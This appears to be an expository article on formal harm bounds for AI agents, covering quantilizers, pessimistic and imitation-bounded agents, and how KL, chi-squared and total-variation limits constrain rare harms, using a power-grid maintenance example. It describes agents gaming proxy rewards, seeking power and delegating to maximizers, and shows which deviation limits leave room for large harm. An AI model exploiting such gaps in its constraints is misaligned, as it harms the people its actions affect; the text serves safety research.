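# Formal harm bounds for quantilizing, pessimistic and imitation-bounded agents

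## What a harm bound relative to trusted behaviour says

A relative harm bound is a theorem that limits how much harm an artificial agent can do relative to behaviour that people already trust, such as the decisions of a team of engineers. If the trusted people seldom do harm, and there is a limit on how far the agent departs from their behaviour, then the agent seldom does harm either. The theorem applies even if nobody has described the harm. AI safety researchers have proved such bounds since the mid-2010s for agents ranging from near-copies of a human demonstrator to planners that leave some of their choices to a human mentor.

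### Why leave the harm undescribed

An agent that plans or learns needs a score to raise. The score its designers write down is a proxy utility, which stands in for what they want but leaves some of it out. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the example, which MIRI's *New paper* repeats, of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and whose score doesn't depend on whether its trades cause a crash.

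A weak agent may do little damage with such a score, but a strong optimizer can do much more. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why with a simple model in which people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy includes only some. The agent can always raise its score a little further by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one, so if the optimization settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system count advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly, and how far it can fall depends on how low the omitted attributes can go.

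*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) argues that even small mistakes in a proxy can do great damage, as leaving out a whole attribute can. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that matches people on the first three settings but gives the collision a score of 1 is right about three of the four settings, yet an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. More generally, the paper proves that when the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, any test that allows even one wrongly valued state will pass some proxy that is catastrophic to optimize. With twenty switches, one error among about a million settings is enough. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is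 to produce such a proxy, but Cross and colleagues still take it as a reason to build agents that optimize less hard, instead of relying on training alone to get the values right.

Designers could also keep correcting the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, a person who updates it at regular intervals can end up better off. Relative harm bounds instead leave the proxy wrong and restrict what the agent can do with it.

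### Engineers, plans and blackouts

Suppose an electricity company wants an agent to pick maintenance plans for its network. A plan lists which lines and transformers the crews will switch off and when. The company ranks plans by a proxy utility U, which measures the money they save and the repairs they complete. U has no term for blackouts, because too many combinations of outages can cause one for anyone to list them. But the company employs engineers who write such plans, and one in a million of their plans causes a blackout.

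The engineers' behaviour is the trusted policy, written τ, where a policy is a possibly randomised rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Slow and unimaginative engineers qualify as long as they keep the power on.

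The harm that U omits is the hidden cost, C. It is zero or positive for every plan, and the designers do not know which plans have a positive C. In the simplest version, C is 1 for a plan that causes a blackout and 0 for any other, so the expected hidden cost of an engineer's plan is one millionth. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides reward in nearly the same way, into an explicit part and an implicit part that the agent never sees. Carey calls a set of demonstrations "k-adequate" if, on average, they lose no more than k through the implicit part. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations meet it.

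Measuring how far the agent has departed from the engineers requires a base distribution, β, which gives the probability that the engineers would write each plan. The density ratio for a plan is the agent's probability of picking it divided by its probability under β. If the engineers would write a plan one time in ten thousand and the agent picks it one time in a hundred, the ratio is 100. The ratio is zero for a plan the agent never picks, and infinite for a plan the agent sometimes picks but that has zero probability under β.

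β and τ are the same in the simplest theorems. In practice, however, β is often a statistical model fitted to the engineers' past plans, and the agent can stay close to the model while behaving very differently from the engineers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish β from τ.

### The common form

With these terms in hand, the theorems share a shape:

harm of the agent ≤ F(harm of the trusted policy, departure from the trusted policy)

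The function F differs from theorem to theorem, but it grows with both of its arguments. The easiest case caps the density ratio. If no plan is more than 100 times as likely under the agent as under the engineers, then plans that cause blackouts, taken together, are also at most 100 times as likely, and the risk is at most one in ten thousand per plan. Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution as ranked by U, has this kind of guarantee. According to MIRI's summary, picking from the top tenth multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and from the top hundredth by at most 100.

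Two papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Conformal Policy Control* starts with a safe policy, whose risk is already below a chosen level, and a second policy trained for reward. Wherever the trained policy's density ratio to the safe one exceeds a limit, the method reduces the ratio to that limit, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A low limit brings back the safe policy, and a very high one leaves the trained policy unchanged. *SteinGate* adds the two ingredients instead of multiplying them. Its bound is the expected value of a function of the cost under a safe reference distribution, plus a multiple of a statistical distance from that reference. The bound holds with high probability if the multiple is large enough for the size of the change in policy.

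The designers don't have to describe the harm, because a theorem of this kind covers every possible hidden cost at once. Suppose the company learns next year that some plans also spill oil into a river. The ceiling of 100 was already limiting spills to 100 times the engineers' own rate, so nobody has to change the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes this point in terms of error. The designers need confidence that the proxy's average error under a trusted distribution is small, but they don't have to estimate the error for any single action.

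The bound depends on C never being negative. If C could be negative for plans with hidden benefits, large benefits in some of the engineers' plans could cancel large hidden harms in others when averaged. An agent might then drop the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones, so the engineers' good average would not limit the harm the agent could cause.

### What varies between the theorems

Theorems differ in how they measure departure from trusted behaviour. A ceiling on the density ratio constrains every plan separately. Many practical methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over the plans the agent would choose. This average can stay modest while a few plans have very large ratios, which matters if those plans cause blackouts. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so a bound has to specify the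 order. For an agent that acts over a long period, some theorems compare the occupancy measures of the agent and the trusted policy, meaning the share of time each spends in each state of the world.

Theorems also differ in whether they bound an expected cost or the probability of a bad event. The two are equal if C is 1 for a blackout and 0 otherwise, but they differ when some harms are larger than others. Suppose an ordinary blackout costs 10 million dollars and happens once in a million plans, which makes an expected cost of 10 dollars per plan. Suppose also that one plan in a billion permanently wrecks the network, at a cost of 100 billion dollars. That adds 100 dollars per plan, ten times as much as ordinary blackouts, from an event that no engineer has ever seen. The usefulness of a bound on expected cost therefore depends on how well we know the contribution of such rare events.

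In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) bound the probabilities of events instead. For any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time, they prove a limit on its probability when their imitator acts. They see an advantage in not having to assume a worst possible loss, because people keep truly devastating events very rare, and a demonstrator who never lets something happen might have an arbitrarily good reason. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that can defer to a mentor. With high probability, it avoids causing certain events that have never happened before, including bad ones, without being given a definition of "bad".

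Finally, the results differ in how the agent gets information about the trusted policy. The cleanest theorems assume the agent knows the policy's exact probabilities. In Carey's experiments, the agents had only recordings of 380 games of video pinball in one case and 3,835 runs of a simulated hopping robot in another. In a third setup, the agent can query a person while it runs. The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does this by letting the demonstrator choose the action, with a probability that shrinks as the imitator learns. With recordings or queries, the agent has to infer what the trusted person would do, and most of the theory assumes it uses Bayesian inference.

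### Learning what the engineers would do

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, its probability before any data come in. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights.

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about the engineers, each with a prior weight of one half. Under the first, they keep a spare line in service in 90 percent of their plans, and under the second, in 50 percent. The learner then reads three plans, all of which keep the spare line. The probability of that run is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the first hypothesis and 0.125 under the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.854, gives posterior weights of about 0.85 and 0.15. The learner averages the two hypotheses' predictions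 using these weights, so it expects the next plan to keep a spare line with probability 0.84.

If the first hypothesis is true, the engineers omit the spare line in 10 percent of plans, but the learned base distribution gives omission a probability of 16 percent. An agent that copied the learned distribution perfectly would omit the line 1.6 times as often as the engineers do. More data would shrink the gap, but the amount needed depends on the prior. If the true hypothesis had started with a weight of one tenth, the same three plans would have raised its weight only to 0.39, and reaching 0.98 would have taken ten such plans in a row.

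All this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. This assumption is called realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant define it as requiring the true source of the observations to have at least some probability in the prior. Suppose the engineers in fact keep the spare line in 70 percent of plans. Neither hypothesis is right, and no amount of data can add the correct one. After a hundred plans, seventy of them with the spare line, the learner puts more than 99.9 percent of its weight on the false hypothesis of 50 percent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even without realizability, the learner's total prediction error stays within a fixed amount of that of any hypothesis on its list. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its weights can swing back and forth for ever. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume realizability throughout and concede that it will not hold in many real settings,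 because a computational model of a person never matches the person exactly.

### The guarantee is only as good as the engineers

Every bound of this form limits harm only relative to the trusted behaviour. If one in fifty of the engineers' plans caused a blackout, a hundredfold ceiling on that probability would be 2, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A twofold ceiling would still restrict the agent, to one blackout in twenty-five plans, but few companies would accept that risk.

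The company also has to estimate the engineers' rate, and a track record is weak evidence about rare harms. If the engineers have written ten thousand plans without a blackout, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that their rate is below about three in ten thousand. Multiplying that by 100 gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the chance of a blackout per plan. Supporting a rate of one in a million from the record alone would take about three million plans without a blackout. The theorem holds in either case, but the bound from the shorter record is 300 times higher.

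Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty about quantilizers when they ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error or choose an acceptable level of risk. They also worry that letting the agent depart further from trusted behaviour seems to improve its performance while raising the risk, until there is a possibly sudden failure. If no departure is allowed, the agent copies the engineers exactly, so it is as safe as they are and its plans are on average no better than theirs.

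## The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 AAAI workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks plans by their proxy utility, keeps the top fraction, and picks from it at random. MIRI presents it as a formal version of satisficing, which means seeking a good enough plan instead of the best one. In one of MIRI's examples, an agent meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. A maximizer would adopt that plan if it scored highest, but a quantilizer is unlikely to because people almost never propose such things.

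### How a quantilizer picks a plan

Suppose the electricity company knows exactly how likely its engineers are to write each plan, so the base distribution β is the same as the trusted policy τ. The company chooses a fraction q and lists the plans from the highest proxy utility U to the lowest. It then goes down the list, adding up the plans' probabilities under β, until the total reaches q. The quantilizer Q picks each plan a with the following probability:

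- Q(a) = β(a)/q if the plan is above the cut-off
- Q(a) = whatever probability is left over if the plan is at the cut-off
- Q(a) = 0 if the plan is below the cut-off

For example, suppose the engineers only ever write four plans. They write the best plan by U 5 percent of the time, and the next three, in descending order, 15, 30 and 50 percent of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks the first plan with probability 0.05/0.1, or 50 percent. The second plan crosses the cut-off, so it gets the remaining 50 percent, and the quantilizer never picks the other two.

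With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the engineers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over only the plans that the engineers might write. Carey calls q the "leniency" of the quantilizer.

### The proof in two lines

No plan is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under β. This is immediate for plans above and below the cut-off. It also holds for the plan at the cut-off, because that plan and the ones above it have a total probability of at least q under β, so the leftover can't exceed β(a)/q. The bound on the hidden cost C follows:

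E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) C(a)

≤ Σ (β(a)/q) C(a) = E_β[C]/q

Here E_Q and E_β are the expected values when the quantilizer and the engineers, respectively, choose the plan. The second line replaces each Q(a) with a number at least as large, which can't lower the sum if C is never negative.

One in a million of the engineers' plans causes a blackout. With q = 0.1, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's plans does, and with q = 0.01, at most one in 10,000. The proof uses U only to rank the plans, so the bound holds for any proxy utility, including one that ranks blackouts first.

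The actual blackout rate depends on U. If a plan's savings are unrelated to its risk of a blackout, the quantilizer causes blackouts at the same rate as the engineers. The rate reaches one in 10,000 only if every plan that causes a blackout is in the top hundredth. That could nearly happen if the dangerous plans were those that switch off many lines at once, since such plans also complete the most repairs.

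All of this concerns a single plan. Taylor showed that quantilizers do worse when they make many decisions in a row.

### How small should q be?

Lowering q raises the average score, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the savings from the engineers' plans are normally distributed, with a mean of $1,000,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000. The top tenth of plans (q = 0.1) then saves $1,175,500 on average, and the top hundredth (q = 0.01) saves $1,266,500. The first tenfold increase in the ceiling on harm therefore adds $175,500 to the average saving, while the second adds only $91,000.

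The company can calculate each quantilizer's guaranteed value by subtracting the highest possible average hidden cost from its average saving. If the engineers' hidden cost averages k dollars per plan, the amount to subtract is k/q. Ordinary blackouts alone make k = $10, and the one-in-a-billion disaster that wrecks the network raises it to $110.

| q | Average saving | Guaranteed value if k = $10 | Guaranteed value if k = $110 |
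|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $999,990 | $999,890 |
| 0.1 | $1,175,500 | $1,175,400 | $1,174,400 |
| 0.01 | $1,266,500 | $1,265,500 | $1,255,500 |
| 0.001 | $1,336,700 | $1,326,700 | $1,226,700 |
| 0.0001 | $1,395,800 | $1,295,800 | $295,800 |

Of these five values, 0.001 is best if k is $10 and 0.01 is best if k is $110. The best choice therefore depends on a kind of disaster that none of the engineers has seen. A company that overlooked it and chose 0.0001 would believe it was guaranteed nearly $1.3 million per plan, when the real guarantee was less than $300,000.

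If the engineers' plans all scored about the same, the company would do best to set q = 1 and copy them, because selection would gain it almost nothing. Pushing q towards zero makes sense only if savings keep rising about as fast as 1/q, far faster than they rise on a bell curve. Taylor also considered an agent that can choose to do nothing, which has a value of zero. Such an agent should act only if the guaranteed value of acting is positive.

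### Why no other policy guarantees more

The cost bound shows that quantilizers are fairly safe. Taylor proved that no equally safe policy scores higher, if the designers know only that C is never negative and that its average under β is at most k.

The proof imagines an adversary who sees the agent's policy P and then chooses C to do as much damage as possible. The adversary must keep the engineers' average hidden cost at k. To get the most out of this budget, the adversary finds the plan a* with the largest density ratio P(a*)/β(a*), gives it a hidden cost of k/β(a*), and gives every other plan a cost of zero. The engineers' average is then exactly k, and the agent's is

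P(a*) × k/β(a*) = k × (the largest density ratio).

The agent's worst case is thus always k times its largest density ratio, so only lowering that ratio improves it.

This rules out some policies that look cautious. For example, an agent might copy the engineers 99 percent of the time and otherwise take the highest-scoring plan, which the engineers would write once in a million times. The density ratio for that plan is about 10,000. With k = $10, the adversary can make the plan cause a $10 million blackout, which makes the agent's expected hidden cost about $100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 departs from the engineers' behaviour every time it picks a plan, but its expected hidden cost is at most $1,000.

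Carey points out that the same problem affects agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy utility and a reward for imitation. Such an agent usually chooses a single plan, however much weight it puts on imitation. If the possible actions are continuous, like the angles of a robot's joints, any single action has zero probability under β, so the expected harm is unbounded.

The quantilizer is the highest-scoring policy whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Under this limit, a policy can give each plan a probability of at most β(a)/q. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plan its maximum probability, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. Any other policy gives some probability to a worse plan while a better one is below its limit, so moving that probability to the better plan would raise the policy's score.

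The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes the problem as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses a probability distribution over plans, and the adversary chooses a non-negative cost C whose average under β is at most 1. The agent receives U − ηC, with η > 0. Since the adversary will put all the cost on the plan with the largest density ratio, the agent's payoff is its average U minus η times that ratio. The agent's equilibrium strategy is a quantilizer whose q depends on η. The last two columns of the table give this payoff for η = 10 and η = 110.

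The game also explains why a quantilizer has to choose at random. The adversary knows the agent's distribution but not which plan the agent will draw. If the agent always chose the same plan, the adversary could put the whole cost on that plan.

In Kosoy's version, C can measure how much the proxy U overrates a plan, rather than a separate kind of harm such as blackouts. Let η be the average amount by which U overrates the engineers' plans, and let C be each plan's overrating divided by η. If U underrates a plan, its overrating is zero. The value of the game is then a lower bound on what the agent achieves by the standard people actually care about, whatever causes U's errors.

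The optimality theorem assumes that an adversary tailors the harm to the agent, which is a pessimistic model of a power network. If the company learned that only plans involving one substation could cause a blackout, it could optimize freely over all other plans and outperform the quantilizer. Taylor suggested a related approach, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, where the designers require the agent to have a low impact only in a restricted domain.

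### When the proxy leaves out benefits

The two-line proof fails if C can be negative, as it can for the many proxies that leave out good effects as well as bad ones. Carey studies this case as a "robust reward problem", where true performance is the explicit reward U plus an implicit reward I. He assumes that the demonstrations are k-adequate, meaning that I averages at least −k over them. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over every I that meets this condition. Taylor's setting is the special case where I is never positive.

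Suppose first that hidden benefits can't exceed some amount c. A short calculation extends the cost bound. The quantity c − I is never negative, so it can take the place of C. Its average over the engineers' plans is at most c + k, so its average over the quantilizer's plans is at most (c + k)/q. Rearranging gives Carey's guarantee:

E_Q[I] ≥ −k/q − (1/q − 1)c

The extra term can be much larger than the original one. Suppose the engineers' plans also train apprentices, a benefit worth up to $1,000 per plan that U ignores. With k = $10 and q = 0.01, the worst possible hidden loss rises from $1,000 per plan to $100,000. The engineers' average may look good because the training offsets about $1,000 of harm per plan. A quantilizer could keep the harmful plans and drop the ones that train apprentices.

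If hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 guarantees nothing. Carey proves that in this case the demonstration distribution itself is the only policy with any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can attach an enormous harm to the first action and an enormous benefit to the second, so that they cancel out for the demonstrators but not for the agent.

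Maximizing can give the best guarantee if hidden losses have a limit c and hidden benefits have no limit. A maximizer then guarantees its highest U minus c, and an imitator guarantees the engineers' average U minus k. Carey shows that no policy has a better guarantee than the better of these two. When the best plan saves $1.5 million and the average plan saves $1 million, the company should maximize if no hidden loss can exceed about $500,000, but copy the engineers if a plan can cause a $10 million blackout.

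A power network might have neither hidden benefits nor unlimited losses. Taylor's cost bound still holds for such a network, but her proof of optimality doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes the adversary can put any amount of cost on a single plan.

Which assumption is realistic depends on the task. Taylor was concerned about cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, sending out a repair crew an hour later changes the traffic, which may prevent one fatal accident and cause another. Ordinary behaviour could have large hidden costs like this, balanced by equally large hidden benefits. If these effects are unrelated to U, they should cancel for the quantilizer too, since its ranking doesn't favour either kind. But the bound also has to cover the case where they are related, and it becomes very weak if the benefits can be large. Quantilization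 is easier to justify for a narrow task whose side effects are nearly all bad.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it only for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot has to move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The third is a video pinball game where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to collect points forever. The proxy is the game score, and the hidden cost depends on how long the ball stays between the bumpers.

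On all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy got high proxy scores but did badly on the true objective. One maximizer left the car on the right-hand hill, and another made the robot lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in every task, although Carey's theorems didn't guarantee this.

The comparison with plain imitation is less encouraging. On the hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, while those with a larger q did about the same. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, even though it was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, since its hidden effect could never be positive.

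This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to exact quantilizers. Carey trained neural networks to copy the highest-scoring recordings, so the networks only approximated a quantilizer. A smaller q also left them with fewer examples. The top tenth of 380 pinball games is only 38. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum about AI, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

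### Armstrong's failure cases

To analyze quantilizers, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined every plan as a point on a graph of proxy utility against hidden cost. Most plans would have modest scores and low costs, a smaller number good scores and low costs, and a few the highest scores and enormous costs. Quantilization can work well in this situation, but if q is too large, the quantilizer mostly picks mediocre plans, and if q is too small, all the plans it can pick have high costs.

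Armstrong also described a case where every high-scoring plan is costly. Even a quantilizer would then do terribly by the standard people care about, and he concluded that the designers had chosen a terrible proxy.

The cost bound shows when the worst cases can occur. If one in a million of the engineers' plans causes a blackout, the top fraction q can consist entirely of such plans only if q is one in a million or less. With q = 0.01, at least 9,999 in 10,000 of the quantilizer's choices cause no blackout, even if every plan that causes one is at the top of the ranking. The company can avoid the worst cases by keeping q far above the engineers' own rate of harm, provided it knows that rate, but the bound doesn't protect it against mediocre plans.

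Armstrong considered an alternative agent that picks from the plans whose scores are within a few percent of the maximum. It would rarely choose a mediocre plan, but he thought it was more likely than a quantilizer to have only costly plans to choose from. It also has no general cost bound, because if the engineers would write a plan that good only one time in a billion, picking from those plans multiplies their probability by a billion.

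He suggested making this second design safer by ensuring that a good, safe plan exists. The designers could ask for one paperclip, cap the score at one, and give the agent steel, tools for melting and stretching it, and a robotic arm. People can be fairly confident that an agent could make a paperclip from these materials, and if one safe plan scores close to the maximum, there are probably many similar ones. For harder tasks, the designers would have to know in advance that a safe plan exists.

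### Why a uniform base is not enough

A quantilizer's guarantee depends entirely on β, which MIRI gives as one limitation of quantilization. Choosing β is harder than the engineers in the running example make it look. A uniform distribution, which gives every possible plan the same probability, is a tempting shortcut because it doesn't require studying human behaviour.

The cost bound still holds for a uniform base, but it limits expected cost only relative to that of a random plan. If half of all random switching plans cause a blackout, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a bound on blackout probability of ten times one half, or 5. This rules nothing out, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even with q = 0.5 the bound is 1, which allows a blackout every time.

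Random plans also give little protection if they are harmless only because they rarely achieve anything. If one random plan in a million does any useful maintenance, the company needs a q of about one in a million to get useful plans, and the ceiling on harm is then a million times the random rate. Discarding useless plans and drawing again has the same effect. The base has to be safe among the plans that accomplish something, and low average harm across all plans doesn't establish that.

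Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more formal reason for concern. They count an action as seeking power if it keeps many options open, as staying alive does. Their simplest example reduces the game Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

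A quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 0.5 picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. The agent is more likely to die than to survive in the two of the six assignments where death has a utility of 10, and more likely to survive in the other four. A maximizer prefers survival in the same four, so softer optimization does not change the two-to-one majority in this example.

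Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for finite sets of options. Suppose that the options available after gaining power contain n copies of the options available without it, where a copy is made by swapping some outcomes for others. Then, for any utility function and every q, at least n times as many ways of reassigning the function's values to the outcomes make a quantilizer with a uniform base favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. The larger set can be many times the size of the smaller one, so the majority can be much greater than two to one.

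The proof works because a uniform base gives every option the same probability. The quantilizer's choice then depends only on the options' utilities, so swapping the utilities of two options swaps their probabilities. A human base breaks this symmetry, so the theorem about uniform bases doesn't apply. The engineers would almost never write a plan to seize control of a neighbouring company's network, and changing U doesn't make them more likely to write one. The cost bound therefore limits such plans for every U.

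The theorem counts all reassignments of utility equally, including many that no designer would choose, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular quantilizer will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

### Delegating to a maximizer

A common objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, and "build a powerful maximizer and let it decide" may well qualify. Carrying out that plan would bring back all the dangers of maximization.

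According to MIRI's summary, Taylor answers that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer's choice of plan depends on the plan's probability under β as well as its score. In effect, the argument applies the cost bound with C equal to 1 for plans that delegate to a maximizer and 0 for all others. If the engineers would write such a plan once in ten million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000 times, however high the plan scores.

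The argument fails if delegation is common under β. Engineers already use optimization software to schedule maintenance, so plans that hand a decision to a program would be common in a base distribution fitted to their work. If one in twenty of their plans did this, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could delegate every time. The engineers' record of harm would be some evidence that the programs they use are safe, but little evidence about a more capable program they had only recently begun to use.

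## Which measures of deviation limit rare harms

A quantilizer limits harm by capping the density ratio, but most developers of language models use KL divergence to measure deviation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function to people's judgments of a model's answers. They then train the model to raise that reward, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps it from drifting too far. Other researchers have used chi-squared divergence or total variation distance. Even with an exact base distribution, the maximum probability of a rare harm differs by factors of thousands between these measures.

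### Four measures

Let P(a) be the probability that the agent picks plan a, and let r(a) = P(a)/β(a) be the plan's density ratio. The four measures are:

- maximum density ratio: the largest value of r(a)
- KL divergence: Σ P(a) ln r(a)
- chi-squared divergence: Σ β(a) (r(a) − 1)²
- total variation distance: ½ Σ |P(a) − β(a)|

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is in nats. Multiplying out the square shows that the chi-squared divergence is the agent's average density ratio minus one. Total variation distance is the amount of probability the agent has moved from some plans to others.

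Suppose the agent picks a certain plan 1 percent of the time, and the engineers would write it once in a hundred million times. The plan's density ratio is a million. It adds about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.14 to the KL divergence, and the agent has moved only 0.01 of its probability to the plan.

To find the worst that each measure allows, sort the plans into those that cause a blackout and those that don't. Let b be the probability of a blackout under β, and p its probability under the agent. The blackout plans as a group have a density ratio of p/b, which is the average of their individual ratios under β. A maximum can't be lower than an average. The other three measures are averages of convex functions of r, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the ratios in each group with their average can't raise them. Any limit on the full list of plans therefore holds for the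 two groups as well:

- density ratio at most M: p ≤ Mb
- KL divergence at most D: p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ D
- chi-squared divergence at most X: p ≤ b + √(X b(1 − b))
- total variation distance at most T: p ≤ b + T

An agent can reach each of these limits by picking from the blackout group more often than the engineers do, while keeping their proportions within each group, so no tighter bound follows from the measure and b alone.

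### From one in a million to 38 percent

Suppose the company caps the density ratio at 100. The agent's KL divergence is then at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is at most 99, because an average can't exceed the maximum. Its total variation distance is at most 0.99. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 reaches all four limits if no plan straddles its cut-off. However, an agent that has to meet only one of the other three limits can be far more dangerous than the quantilizer.

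| Measure | Limit | Highest blackout probability if b is one in a million | Highest blackout probability if b is one in a billion | Limit needed to guarantee 1 in 10,000 if b is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 100 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.0098 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% | 0.00036 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 0.0001 |

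With p = 0.381, the first term of the inequality is 0.381 × ln(381,000) = 4.896 and the second is 0.619 × ln(0.619) = −0.297, which gives the KL figure of 4.60. A limit of 10 nats allows a blackout probability of about 76 percent, and a limit of 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), allows the agent to cause a blackout every time. Cohen and colleagues used limits of this size in the experiments for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, where they let language models diverge by 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

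The table also shows that safer engineers reduce the worst case only a little under a KL limit. If blackouts become a thousand times rarer under β, the worst case falls by the same factor under a density ratio cap and about 32-fold under a chi-squared limit. Under the KL limit it falls only from 38 to 25 percent, because p depends roughly on the logarithm of b. Under a total variation limit it hardly changes.

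Reversing the order of the two distributions makes the KL limit even weaker. A limit of 4.6 nats on the divergence of β from P, instead of P from β, allows the agent to cause blackouts 99 percent of the time and to do things the engineers would never do.

### From probabilities to costs

A cap on the density ratio also bounds expected harm without further assumptions, as in the proof for the quantilizer. To bound expected harm with a limit on KL divergence or total variation, the company must also know the most harm a single plan can do.

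Suppose no plan has a hidden cost above c, and the engineers' plans cost k on average. We can replace each plan's cost C(a) with a lottery that costs c with probability C(a)/c and nothing otherwise. This doesn't change the expected cost or the density ratios, since the agent and the engineers face the same lottery for each plan. The bounds on probability therefore apply with b = k/c, and the agent's expected cost is at most c times the resulting p.

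For ordinary blackouts, k is $10 and c is $10 million, so b is again one in a million. With the limits in the table, the expected hidden cost per plan could reach $3.8 million under the KL limit and $9.9 million under the total variation limit, compared with $1,000 under the density ratio cap. If the company doesn't know c, the KL and total variation limits give no bound, because the same average k could come from rarer and costlier disasters. Making a disaster half as likely and twice as costly leaves k unchanged but barely lowers p, so the expected cost under these limits nearly doubles.

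A chi-squared limit falls in between. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected cost is at most k + √(X Var(C)), where Var(C) is the variance of the hidden cost under β. The cost can be unbounded, but its variance must be finite and known to the company. For ordinary blackouts, the standard deviation is about $10,000, so a chi-squared limit of 99 allows an expected cost of about $99,500. For the one-in-a-billion disaster that costs $100 billion, the standard deviation is about $3.2 million, so the same limit allows about $31 million. The density ratio cap limits the expected cost of that disaster to $10,000 per plan.

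### What an agent does with a total variation budget

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes expected utility within a limit on total variation distance from β, any action it takes more often than β does must maximize expected utility, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. The agent therefore devotes all of its permitted deviation to maximization, even when the limit is small.

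The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy raises the probability of an action that doesn't maximize utility. Moving a small part of that increase to a utility-maximizing action raises expected utility. Taking probability from the first action lowers the total variation distance by at least as much as adding it to the second raises it, so the new policy is still within the limit. The original policy therefore wasn't optimal.

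For a single choice with T = 0.01, the agent replaces the lowest-scoring 1 percent of the engineers' plans with the highest-scoring plan of all, which may be one the engineers would never write. This is nearly the same as copying the engineers 99 percent of the time and maximizing the score the rest of the time.

The theorem holds even when β is a perfect copy of a trustworthy policy. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer KL divergence, which is infinite if the agent does something that has zero probability under β. Density ratio caps and chi-squared limits share this property. It protects only against events that are impossible under β, and most of the harms that worry the electricity company are rare but possible.

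### A KL penalty can be safer than a KL limit

The 38 percent figure is what a KL limit allows. What an agent actually does depends on its proxy utility U and on whether the designers impose a limit or charge a penalty. With a penalty, the agent maximizes E_P[U] − λ KL(P‖β), where λ is the penalty weight. Define a policy P* by

P*(a) = β(a) exp(U(a)/λ)/Z, where Z = E_β[exp(U/λ)].

Substituting this into the objective gives

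E_P[U] − λ KL(P‖β) = λ ln Z − λ KL(P‖P*).

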